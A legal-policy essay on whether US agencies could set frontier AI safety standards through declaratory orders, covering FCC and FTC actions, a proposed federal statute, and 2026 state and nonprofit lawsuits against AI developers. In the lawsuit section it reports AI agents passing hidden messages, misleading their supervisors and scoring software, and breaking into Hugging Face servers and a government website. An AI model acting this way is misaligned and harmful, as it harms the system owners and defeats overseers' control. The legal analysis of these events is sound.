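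The court held that an agency must use rulemaking to change the law and establish rules of widespread application. The FTC conceded that the dealership's practice was common in the industry. Its order depended on a provision of commercial law that 49 states had enacted in nearly identical words, and the agency had attached a summary of its decision, apparently to inform other dealers. The national association of car dealers had tried unsuccessfully to join the case. The FTC was also conducting a rulemaking on credit practices at the time.

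Taken literally, the decision would forbid much of what *Chenery* and *Bell Aerospace* allow, because most important agency decisions affect people other than the named party. Judge Reinhardt made this objection when the full court declined to rehear the case. He thought some colleagues might have read the decision more narrowly, as a ban on adopting a standard in a single case while a rulemaking on the same standard is pending.

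Lawson and Postell want courts to restrain agencies more, but they concede that this decision and a similar one about immigration are a "historical anomaly" that later courts have not developed. A developer would therefore have a weak case if it objected only that an order was general. Its case would be stronger if the agency had proposed a testing rule, met resistance, and then declared the same standard in an order.

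### The attack on *Chenery*

*Chenery* is the main authority for letting agencies choose between rules and cases, so anyone who wants to limit general declaratory orders has a reason to attack it. Lawson and Postell argue that later courts have read too much into the decision. Only four justices signed the opinion, and the Court decided the case five to two. The opinion expressed a preference for rules, and it justified the agency's order as an application of a statute that required company reorganizations to be "fair and equitable". A court can review whether an agency has applied a statute correctly.

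They also argue that the Constitution bars Congress from taking away a person's property by inventing a new standard of conduct in that person's own case, so Congress cannot authorize an agency to do so either. They admit that this argument is so far from current law that a litigant who relied on it would be "quixotic at best".

Their practical proposal is more modest and would also apply to declaratory orders. If an order only interprets a statute, courts should review the interpretation and protect people from unfair surprise. If the order creates a new duty, it contains what the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson calls an "embedded rule". The agency should then follow the rulemaking procedure or show good cause for skipping it, for example because delay would harm the public interest. An agency that feared an imminent AI disaster might try to rely on that exception.

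The history is a good reason not to treat *Chenery* as unlimited, but the Supreme Court strongly reaffirmed it in *Bell Aerospace*. The complaint about surprise is also weaker here. It is strongest when a party first learns of a standard from the order that penalizes it, as the managers in *Chenery* did. A declaratory order that applies only to future conduct largely avoids that unfairness, but it also looks more like a rule.

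### Florida's racetracks

Florida has tried to separate declaratory statements from rules by statute. Under the Florida Statutes' *Declaratory statement by agencies* (2025), anyone who is substantially affected may ask a state agency how a law applies to the "petitioner's particular set of circumstances". The agency must publish notice of the petition and answer or refuse within 90 days. Another part of Florida law makes rulemaking "not a matter of agency discretion", so an agency with a general policy is supposed to put it in a rule, which is close to the reverse of *Chenery*.

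The limit to one petitioner's circumstances is not strict. Until 1996 the statute referred to those circumstances "only", and some courts rejected any answer that would also apply to other people. The legislature then deleted "only". Soon afterwards, a group of racetracks asked the state's gambling regulator how to divide the money from uncashed tickets on rebroadcast horse races. The regulator answered, and said it would also begin making a rule because other tracks might have the same dispute.

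An appeals court set the agency's answer aside because it would affect the whole industry. The state supreme court overturned that judgment in *Florida Department of Business & Professional Regulation v. Investment Corporation of Palm Beach*, in a decision written by Justice Lewis (1999). The court approved an earlier ruling that an agency may answer a question that interests many people, but may not use the answer in place of a rule to make everyone follow a general policy.

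Florida's courts also stopped requiring a live controversy, a change Ansbacher (2003) traces in *The evolution of declaratory statements*. In 1979 judges borrowed the test for declaratory judgments and asked for an "actual, present and practical need". By 2002 they were telling agencies to normally refuse to rule on conduct that had already happened, because declaratory statements were meant to help people choose a course in advance. Ansbacher concluded that nobody knew the proper scope of these statements any longer.

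That seems too pessimistic, at least where an agency does what the gambling regulator did. The regulator answered the tracks that had asked and began a rulemaking for the rest, much as the federal Comptroller of the Currency did with Georgia's lending law. An agency could likewise tell one frontier AI developer what existing law requires for a model the developer has described, and collect evidence about other models in a separate rulemaking.

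### How abstract is too abstract?

No court has set out a complete test for when a declaratory order becomes a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule is little help, because it covers agency statements of "general or particular applicability and future effect", which would include even the reply to the baker about her van. But the decisions suggest five factors: who the order affects, how specific the facts are, how immediate the effect is, whether the order is consistent with existing law, and what notice people had.

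Suppose a safety group asks an agency how long before release a developer must let outside evaluators test a frontier model. The agency declares that 30 days is presumptively reasonable for every frontier developer.

Few companies can afford to train frontier models, which would help the agency, because it could name most of them and send each a copy of the petition. In this respect, the developers are more like the gas producers in *Mobil* than like all the local governments in the country. But the order would also apply to companies that do not exist yet, which the agency could not notify.

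The petition would be weak on facts because it describes no particular model. The order about Texas warehouses also covered an unknown number of businesses, but it survived because the agency had described the shipments in detail. The agency here could likewise specify what a model can do and what kind of access evaluators need.

The effect would be no more immediate than it was in *City of Arlington*. A developer that allowed only 20 days would not learn whether it had broken the law until a later case. If the agency instead declared that releasing a certain kind of model without any outside test violates the statute, developers would know immediately that such a release was illegal.

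An agency would probably have the most trouble showing that its order is consistent with existing law. The FCC at least had a statute that required towns to act within a reasonable time. The Fifth Circuit also deferred to the FCC's view of its own authority, which courts no longer do. An agency that read a general ban on unfair practices to require a 30-day testing period, for instance, would have to explain why the statute requires testing at all, and why for 30 days.

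An agency has more control over notice than over the other factors, and notice strongly influenced the outcome of both FCC cases. The agency could publish the exact standard it was considering, allow enough time for comments and respond to them, which would probably satisfy the Fifth Circuit and remove most of the Ninth Circuit's objections. But it would then have nearly completed a rulemaking, so it might as well issue a rule if it has the power to make one. If it lacks that power, a court would have good reason to suspect it of using a declaratory order to get around the limits Congress set.

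## Whether an American agency could declare safety standards for frontier AI

Section 554(e) gives agencies a procedure for answering legal questions but no power over new subjects. Congress has never required AI developers to test frontier models before release, so an agency that wanted to declare such a duty would have to find it in a statute written for another purpose.

An American agency could declare safety standards for frontier AI more easily under some statutes than others. The FCC has applied one old law to AI without difficulty and has considered applying another that fits AI much less well.

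### Cloned voices

In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them to stay home from the state's primary. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has consented, but it does not define "artificial".

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a declaratory ruling released on February 8, confirmed that the robocall ban covers voice cloning. Two months earlier, the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls, said that the ban appeared to cover voice cloning, and asked for comments. It reasoned in the ruling that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking. A federal appeals court had described the term "artificial" in much the same way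 in 2023. The FCC had ruled in 2020 that a call center could not avoid the law by having a live agent choose which recorded clips to play, and in 2024 it refused to exempt software described as being as good as a live agent. Businesses that use AI voices must therefore get consent, identify themselves and, in telemarketing calls, offer a way to opt out.

The ruling applied to every caller in the country, took effect immediately and did not arise from a dispute between parties. But no commenter opposed its conclusions, and 26 state attorneys general had supported them. The FCC already regulated robocalls, and the answer depended on the ordinary meaning of the word "artificial". Commissioner Geoffrey Starks asked, "What is voice cloning, if not the use of an artificial voice?" An agency setting a safety standard for frontier models would have to predict how good the technology will become and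 decide how much risk is acceptable, and the FCC did not have to do either.

### One sentence about state AI laws

In September 2025 the FCC opened a broad inquiry into state and local rules that delay construction of telephone and fiber lines. Most of its questions concerned slow permits and high fees, but it also asked whether laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" were effectively prohibiting telecommunications service over wires. Section 253 of the Communications Act forbids states and cities to prohibit such service, so federal law would override any AI law that had that effect.

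Section 253(d) lets the FCC preempt a specific state or local requirement after notice and comment. In an earlier order about local bans on construction, the FCC had also concluded that it could issue declaratory rulings on whole types of law, even without a request. It now repeated that nothing in section 253 stops it from declaring "a category of state or local laws" inconsistent with the section. It was describing its power over all kinds of local rules, not AI laws in particular. Still, a state that read the two passages together had reason to worry that the FCC might declare many AI laws unenforceable without examining each one.

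The FCC cited *Chisholm* and a 1984 decision in which the D.C. Circuit let it use a declaratory ruling to displace state and local limits on entry into one kind of satellite television business. The 1984 decision is useful support because it concerned a category of state regulation. The FCC also cited *City of Arlington*, an odder choice because the Fifth Circuit expressed serious doubts about the FCC's own ruling in that case. The FCC quoted the court's statement that an agency does not need a specific dispute, but not those doubts. It also quoted the court's description of proper declaratory rulings as answering "concrete and narrow questions of law", but a question about every state law on AI does not fit that description well.

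At about the same time, the FCC used a proposal on wireless networks to ask the public to "provide legal theories" for its authority to preempt state AI rules, according to HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). Agencies often invite comment on their authority, but usually after forming a theory of their own.

### What the FCC's supporters wanted

FCC chair Brendan Carr said the agency would explore whether it could block "heavy handed" state AI laws, but experts interviewed for Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) doubted that it could. The telecommunications trade group INCOMPAS and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the inquiry.

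Their best argument is that phone companies use AI to route calls, detect fraud and repair faults, so a state that restricted those uses severely enough might leave a company unable to offer its service. Section 253 covers any state "legal requirement" with that effect and makes no exception for requirements about software. According to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026), INCOMPAS called the proposed preemption "targeted" because it would not regulate AI models "writ large". The group wanted the FCC to consider laws that limit AI in network management, fraud prevention and permit automation.

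This argument is sound but narrow. A state law that stopped a company from automatically rerouting calls around a broken cable might well violate section 253. But INCOMPAS defended the proposal partly by saying that it would leave AI models alone, so its argument doesn't support FCC power over how developers test them.

### What the states replied

In December 2025, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, urged the FCC to leave the question to Congress. Their *Reply Comments* (State of Arizona et al., 2025) objected mainly that the FCC had no authority. The Communications Act defines telecommunications as sending the information a user chooses, between points the user chooses, without changing it. The attorneys general said that a chatbot is an "information service" outside the FCC's regulatory power because it generates and transforms information.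 They relied on *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), in which the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC cannot preempt state law in an area it cannot regulate.

The FCC helped to weaken its own claim to authority over AI. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, notes that the agency gave up most of its authority over broadband during the first Trump administration by classifying broadband as an information service. A federal appeals court has since held that this classification is correct as a matter of law. AI services reach their users over broadband, so they are even further removed from telecommunications. Public Knowledge also considers the FCC's "ancillary" authority over matters closely connected to its main duties. Courts have refused to extend that authority to what happens before or after a transmission, such as copying a broadcast on a home device.

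The attorneys general also complained that neither the FCC nor its supporters had defined AI. They warned that the FCC might stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer whose electronically filed brief cited invented cases. This example is exaggerated, since a rule for lawyers does not prevent anyone from providing phone service. But it shows how hard it was to tell from the inquiry which laws were at risk, when states have passed AI laws on many subjects, such as deepfakes, rent-setting software and consumer scams.

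The FCC has said that a state rule must "materially inhibit" a company's ability to compete before section 253 applies, and the Ninth Circuit requires an actual or effective prohibition rather than a possible one. The FCC had not identified an AI law that had either effect on any network, and the attorneys general argued that a ruling without such evidence would be arbitrary.

Their last objection, inadequate notice, depends on what the FCC does next. BBK's *Local Governments Must Prepare to Respond to FCC Inquiry* (2025) explains that an inquiry may lead to either proposed rules or a declaratory ruling. If the FCC proposed to preempt a described set of laws and took comments on the proposal, the objection would lose most of its force. The objection would be strong if the FCC went straight from the inquiry to a ruling, as it did with cloned voices. Before the cloned-voice ruling, though,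 the FCC had at least told the public what it expected to conclude.

Nineteen states made a similar argument about the wireless proposal in *Reply Comments* (State of California et al., 2026). Both disputes were about removing state duties, but the principle from *Mozilla* also matters for whether the FCC can create federal ones. If the FCC has no authority to regulate AI models, it cannot declare safety standards for them either.

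### After the December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It calls for "a minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones and gives the FCC and the FTC roles in overriding state AI laws.

A presidential order directed the FCC's chair to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This is the closest any president has come to asking the FCC for a general AI standard, although it would cover disclosure rather than safety. The order cannot give the FCC authority it lacks, and it requires agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law".

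FedScoop reported that Carr told Congress, "We're going to initiate a proceeding." But his 90-day deadline would not start until the Commerce Department published a list of onerous state AI laws. Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time*, written in or after May 2026, describes both the list and the FCC's proceeding as stalled. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* reviewed the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws. It covered the executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement, but no FCC proceeding on disclosure.

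The FTC had until March 11 to explain when its statute overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". It voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comment on a draft. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* summarizes the theory that a company might be deceiving consumers if it distorts an AI system's output for an undisclosed purpose. The FTC gave Colorado's AI Act as an example of a state law that federal law would preempt "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado's governor had already signed a replacement for that act in May.

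The draft makes a stronger claim to power over AI companies than over the states. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls the draft's theory of deception fairly aggressive but finds no meaningful argument for preemption. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, predicted this difficulty in February. The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law or take over the whole field of consumer protection, so a state law would give way only if a company could not obey both state and federal law. Even then, Jung argues, the FTC would have to make a formal rule through procedures more demanding than ordinary notice and comment.

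In a policy statement that was still only a proposal in late November, the FTC took the position that its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices covers how AI models behave. A policy statement is not a declaratory order, but a safety group could try to build on that position.

### A petition to the FTC

Suppose an association of biosecurity researchers petitions the FTC for a declaratory order. The order would declare it an unfair practice for a company to release a model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon before an outside body has evaluated the model.

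The FTC is a better choice than the FCC. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in nearly every industry, and the FTC has already brought cases against companies that sell AI products. Section 5 therefore covers AI developers, but the association still has to show that the statute lets the FTC impose a general condition on releasing a product.

A developer would object that Congress has already told the FTC how to make general requirements about unfair practices, and deliberately made the process difficult. A declaratory order would avoid ordinary notice and comment as well as the extra procedures Jung describes. The FTC would gain more from this shortcut than most agencies would, so a court would have more reason to be suspicious. The developer could also cite the Ninth Circuit's decision on repossessed cars, in which the FTC lost because it had made general policy through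 a single case, though that precedent is isolated.

#### Would this be a major question?

The **major questions doctrine** would probably be a more serious obstacle. Courts applying it expect Congress to speak clearly if it wants an agency to decide a matter of vast economic and political importance. The attorneys general raised it against the FCC, citing *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court blocked a rule requiring large employers to make their workers either get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take regular tests. Although the federal workplace safety agency had a broadly worded statute and was responding to a deadly disease, the Court thought Congress had given it power over workplace hazards, not over public health in general.

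The petition is uncomfortably similar. The association wants the FTC, which protects consumers from bad business practices, to protect the whole population from biological attack. Congress has also been openly divided over frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a bill, and members of the House have since proposed federal safety duties. A court could easily conclude that Congress has kept the decision for itself.

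The FTC could reasonably defend such a declaration. Congress wrote section 5 in general terms so that the agency could deal with unforeseen practices, and an AI release is at least a commercial practice. The declaration would require only a few wealthy companies to commission a test, and they would not have to abandon a product.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because a developer could not release the model until the test was done. Someone would also have to decide what happens if the model fails. If the developer must then hold the model back, the order starts to resemble a licensing system, which Congress normally creates expressly, as it did for new drugs. The FTC would probably lose on this ground.

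#### Who has it injured?

The FTC Act also limits what the agency may call unfair. A practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits to consumers or to competition.

Parts of this test favor the association. An epidemic would be a substantial injury, and people couldn't avoid it by reading a chatbot's terms of service. The victims might never have used the model, so the FTC would have to count the general public as consumers. It would also have to weigh the danger against the benefits of releasing models sooner, such as faster medical research, but an evaluation lasting a few weeks would reduce those benefits only slightly.

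The word "likely" is difficult to apply to improbable but catastrophic harms. If a release had a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a million deaths, the expected toll would be a thousand lives, enough to justify precautions, but few people would call those deaths likely. The association could argue that the required likelihood should fall as the potential harm grows, as the International Court of Justice did for environmental harm, but the FTC Act's wording does not obviously allow this.

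The association also has to show that the injury comes from releasing models without an outside evaluation, the only practice it is asking the FTC to ban. That link is uncertain, because an untested model with good safeguards may injure nobody and a tested one may still help a terrorist. The FTC would need evidence that outside evaluations catch dangers that developers miss, and that developers then fix them. Its present leadership would be hard to persuade with any argument based on possible misuse, since Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* reports that it set aside an order against the AI writing service Rytr in December 2025.

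#### Is the question too abstract?

The petition's abstractness is its easiest problem to fix. The association already asks for a flat requirement rather than a presumption. The FTC could describe the type of model in detail, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did with the Texas freight, and publish the proposed standard for comment.

Careful drafting would not change the fact that only a test can show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Cautious developers would pay for outside tests of any model that might be near the threshold, while a careless one could truthfully say it had no reason to think its model was dangerous. The FTC could require every developer of a large model to check, but that would add another duty that Congress had not mentioned.

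#### A smaller petition

The FTC would probably not reach these questions. It can refuse to issue a declaratory order if it gives a rational explanation, and it could cite administration policy. Holland & Knight reports that the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do. In May 2026 officials were considering mandatory clearance for some frontier models, which a White House adviser compared to drug approval. But Trump's June order kept testing voluntary, and CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the order also dropped an earlier plan to give the government 90 days of early access.

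A narrower petition based on deception would have a better chance. Suppose a developer tells customers that outside experts test all its most capable models, then releases one they have not tested. The association could ask the FTC to declare that this misleads consumers. Holland & Knight notes that the FTC still pursues false statements about AI products. The agency would have to show only that the promise was misleading and mattered to customers, without having to predict a catastrophe.

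Such an order would require developers to keep their promises without setting what those promises must be. A developer could therefore comply by promising less, except where a state law required the promise. This is roughly as far as the FTC could go under its present statute without a serious dispute over its authority.

### What Congress would have to supply

To go further, an agency would need a statute that specifies the subject and which developers it covers, and lets the agency decide how much safety is enough. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a plan for such a statute, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The plan begins with a weakness in the state laws, which require developers to publish safety frameworks but do not ensure that the frameworks are any good.

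ARI would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations, or started to, and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. Each framework would have to address five dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
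- offensive cyber capability
- the automation of AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations by foreign states
- autonomy, including the loss of human control

Developers would still write their own frameworks, but these would have to meet binding minimum standards that the regulator would set and update on a fixed cycle. Each framework would have to state which test results trigger a response and the conditions for stopping development or release. Government examiners would check whether each developer was following its framework and whether the framework met the standards. ARI models the examiners who would inspect developers' safety practices on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Private evaluators might later take over some compliance checks, but only the government could judge whether a framework was adequate.

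This would solve most of the petition's problems. The agency would not have to describe a biological attack as an unfair trade practice, and it would have the clear authority from Congress that a court might look for. Examiners would give the regulator its own evidence about particular models. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research, because ARI worries that automation could make models advance faster than the regulator can revise its standards.

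ARI's rule that standards may never fall below a level already set is more questionable. The science of testing models is young, and some early requirements will probably turn out to be useless. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if the public remained at least as safe, but that might be hard to prove.

Under ARI's proposal, senior officials could respond to a sudden danger by ordering a developer to stop training a model, stop using it internally or withdraw it from the public. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The proposal thus separates general standards from the urgent decision about one model, which would involve a concrete dispute that a judge could hear.

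The plan is an outline rather than a bill, so Congress would still have to choose a procedure for setting the standards. It could require a license for each frontier model. The Administrative Procedure Act treats licensing as adjudication, so the agency could decide each application without notice and comment, based on that model's test results. Congress could also exempt the general licensing criteria from notice and comment, so that the agency could revise them as quickly as the technology changed.

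The speed would be valuable, but the criteria would in effect be general standards. They would determine which models the public could use, and outside researchers would have no right to point out that a required test did not work. ARI's emergency power looks like a better way to gain speed, because it applies only to an immediate danger and puts the decision before a judge within days.

Congress would also have to decide what happens to state laws. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reported in August that opposition to preemption had stalled a bipartisan federal framework.

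ARI would let a developer satisfy a state requirement by meeting a federal one only if the federal requirement covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. States could require more. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, seems to be moving in the same direction. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. But Broadband Breakfast reports that one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, called in November for a version that would leave more protective state laws in place. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is not yet clear what form the party's work on AI will take.

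If Trahan's version passed, somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. Congress could give that job to an agency, and a declaratory order would suit it well. A developer could ask whether Illinois's yearly audit requires more than a federal examination does. The agency would then be comparing two known legal texts, as Congress had directed.

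## Lawsuits that ask courts to set AI safety conditions before a catastrophe

Congress has given no agency clear power to set safety standards for frontier AI, and some state officials and nonprofits have asked courts to impose conditions instead. Between September and November 2026, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval, eight other states sought a limit on self-improving models, and four nonprofits asked for a freeze on more capable models at five companies.

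These suits have named parties and concern past incidents, so a judge could decide them without giving an advisory opinion. But the orders the plaintiffs want would control future models, much as a regulation would. A judge who found that a company had misled its customers would have little trouble ordering it to stop, but would find it much harder to justify an order deciding which models the company may build.

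### Florida's complaint and motion

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court on June 1. Prosecutors had reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people and shooting six others at Florida State University in 2025, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*.

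Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, all under Florida law. He accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design and creating a **public nuisance**, which broadly means harming the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Many of the injuries he describes are to ChatGPT users, such as teenagers who harmed themselves. He also mentions human extinction when he argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. He claims OpenAI could have made the product safer by following its own scientists' advice on testing.

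Uthmeier asked the court to find that selling ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance and that OpenAI breached its duty of care to consumers. Those findings would work rather like a declaratory judgment. He also sought damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and permanent orders about children's data and misleading safety claims. He did not specifically ask the court to restrict new models.

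OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that the count on children's data depended on a federal privacy law. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Article III does not bind state courts, so OpenAI can't rely on the federal standing rules there, although Florida has its own limits on what judges may decide.

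On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would last until the case ends. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), it would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from developing new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. OpenAI would also have to warn users of the risks every time they log in and prevent the chatbot from speaking in the first person.

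Uthmeier relied heavily on statements by OpenAI's leaders. Five days earlier, Altman had told the UN Security Council that companies should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that they can keep it under human control. Uthmeier wrote that OpenAI's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", and that he was answering their cry for help.

His short request about new models would amount to a licensing system for one company. A judge who granted it would have to decide who counts as independent, what the safeguards must achieve, and whether a small experimental model also needs approval. ARI's plan for a federal regulator would assign these kinds of decisions to permanent staff who could revise them. A state trial judge would have to make them using evidence from two opposing sides and enforce them through contempt of court.

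OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion, after an agent found a gap in its training environment and reached a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. For those models, the two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should decide when training could resume. The judge had not ruled on the motion by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

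### The break-in at Hugging Face

The plaintiffs' best evidence of danger is a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Uthmeier describes it in detail in his motion, which WPTV summarizes.

OpenAI had been training agents to keep working at a task even when there was no legitimate way to finish it. From May, groups of these agents learned to exchange messages through an internal program called Artifactory, and eventually reached the internet. Nobody noticed for weeks, until their messages crashed the system and OpenAI fixed the specific weakness they had used. The new agents it launched on July 8 soon rediscovered the messaging method and developed ways to mislead their human supervisors and the software that scored their work.

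Part of that scoring ran on Hugging Face's servers. More than 500 agents worked together to break in, using stolen credentials they had found on the web. Hugging Face's employees watched the attack happen and destroyed some of their own servers, but could not stop it. The attack ended on July 12 for unknown reasons.

On August 4, state attorneys general complained to OpenAI that, in the incident, the company had switched off the filters that normally keep its models from dangerous hacking and had not confirmed that the test environment was sealed (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot", according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

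This evidence largely rebuts the objection that the plaintiffs are asking about a hypothetical technology, because the attack had a victim and a date, and engineers can testify about what went wrong. Florida also cites other incidents, including an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government website in June. OpenAI did not learn of that breach until August and told the Australian government in September.

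The evidence gives less support to the broadest orders. Hugging Face suffered a computer intrusion, while Florida's suit is mainly about harm to consumers in Florida. The failures also suggest fairly specific remedies. A judge could bar OpenAI from testing agents with their hacking filters off until an outside expert had checked that the environment was sealed, or require it to notify victims within a few days. Either order would fit the facts much better than a ban on every new model that lacks outside approval.

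### Eight states and self-improving models

On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. All are Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes, a Democrat. They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They want penalties, damages and changes to how the chatbot treats young users.

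They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

The states are addressing a danger that many AI researchers take seriously, but their condition would be very difficult to enforce. An injunction should state clearly what a company must not do, since the company can be punished for disobeying it. A model might count as self-improving if it redesigned its own training without human help, or if it only wrote some of the code for its successor. "Human values" is even less precise, because people disagree about values and there is no accepted test of whether a model is aligned with them. "Ensure" could require proof, which would in practice make the condition a ban, or only a reasonable effort, which OpenAI will claim it already makes.

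Eight separate courts could also give the same words eight different meanings. Congress or a federal agency could at least define them once.

Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes West Virginia's attorney general, John McCuskey, listing "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" with deaths and cyberattacks among the harms the public has already suffered. A court can deal with deaths and cyberattacks in the usual way, by asking what happened and who caused it, but a threat of collapse is a prediction, and calling it an existing injury does not make it easier to prove.

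Other states have since sued as well. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October under its consumer protection law, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

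### A freeze at five companies

On November 12, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits made the broadest request, an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. No defendant had responded in court when Bot Mutiny published *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) the next day.

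The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which lets a court stop business practices that are unfair or break another law. Athrappully reports that the groups accuse the companies of violating three state policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorized access. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

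The claim about unauthorized access has the firmest legal basis, because breaking into computers is plainly illegal and the groups can point to real intrusions. The groups also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Without that law, OpenAI might argue that nobody at the company chose to attack Hugging Face.

The claim about frontier AI policy is weaker. California's legislature addressed frontier AI directly in SB 53 and chose to require transparency. The companies can reasonably argue that a judge should not turn a disclosure law into a ban on development.

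A freeze would raise its own difficulties, though it looks easier to apply than a test of human values. Capability has no single scale. A new model might be better at biology and worse at programming, or no smarter than the old one but a hundred times cheaper to run. Each company would also have its own ceiling, so the order would preserve the current ranking of the five. The company furthest ahead on the day of the order could keep selling a model that the other four were forbidden to match.

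#### Whose money was lost?

A state attorney general can sue under a consumer protection law on the public's behalf. Private plaintiffs face a stricter test under California's Unfair Competition Law. They must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, so they can't sue based only on fear of a catastrophe.

The nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of each company's models, according to Boston 25 News. Staff time costs money, so this is at least the kind of loss that can support a right to sue. The companies will probably reply that a campaign group should not be able to give itself that right by choosing to spend money on a cause. The groups would have a better answer if they had worked on related problems before, the companies' conduct disrupted that work, and the expense was separate from the cost of preparing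 the lawsuit.

Even if the plaintiffs pass this test, their injury is small compared with the remedy they seek. A judge could accept that a nonprofit lost some staff time and still doubt that this loss justifies stopping research at five of the largest AI developers.

### How likely must the harm be?

Courts can issue an injunction before any injury occurs. If a builder is about to dig a pit that will undermine the house next door, the homeowner can ask a judge to stop the digging. But to get an order before trial, a plaintiff must normally show that they have a good chance of winning the case and that, without the order, they are likely to suffer serious harm that money could not put right later. The judge also weighs the burden on the defendant and the public interest.

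A catastrophe caused by AI would easily be serious enough, and money could not repair it. The nonprofits point to a filing with financial regulators in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst AI disasters. This is a good argument for acting early, because the threat of damages cannot fully deter a company if the damages would exceed what the company or its insurers could pay.

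Likelihood is harder to show, and the plaintiffs again quote the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, wrote in September 2026 that there was "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term, and that he did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

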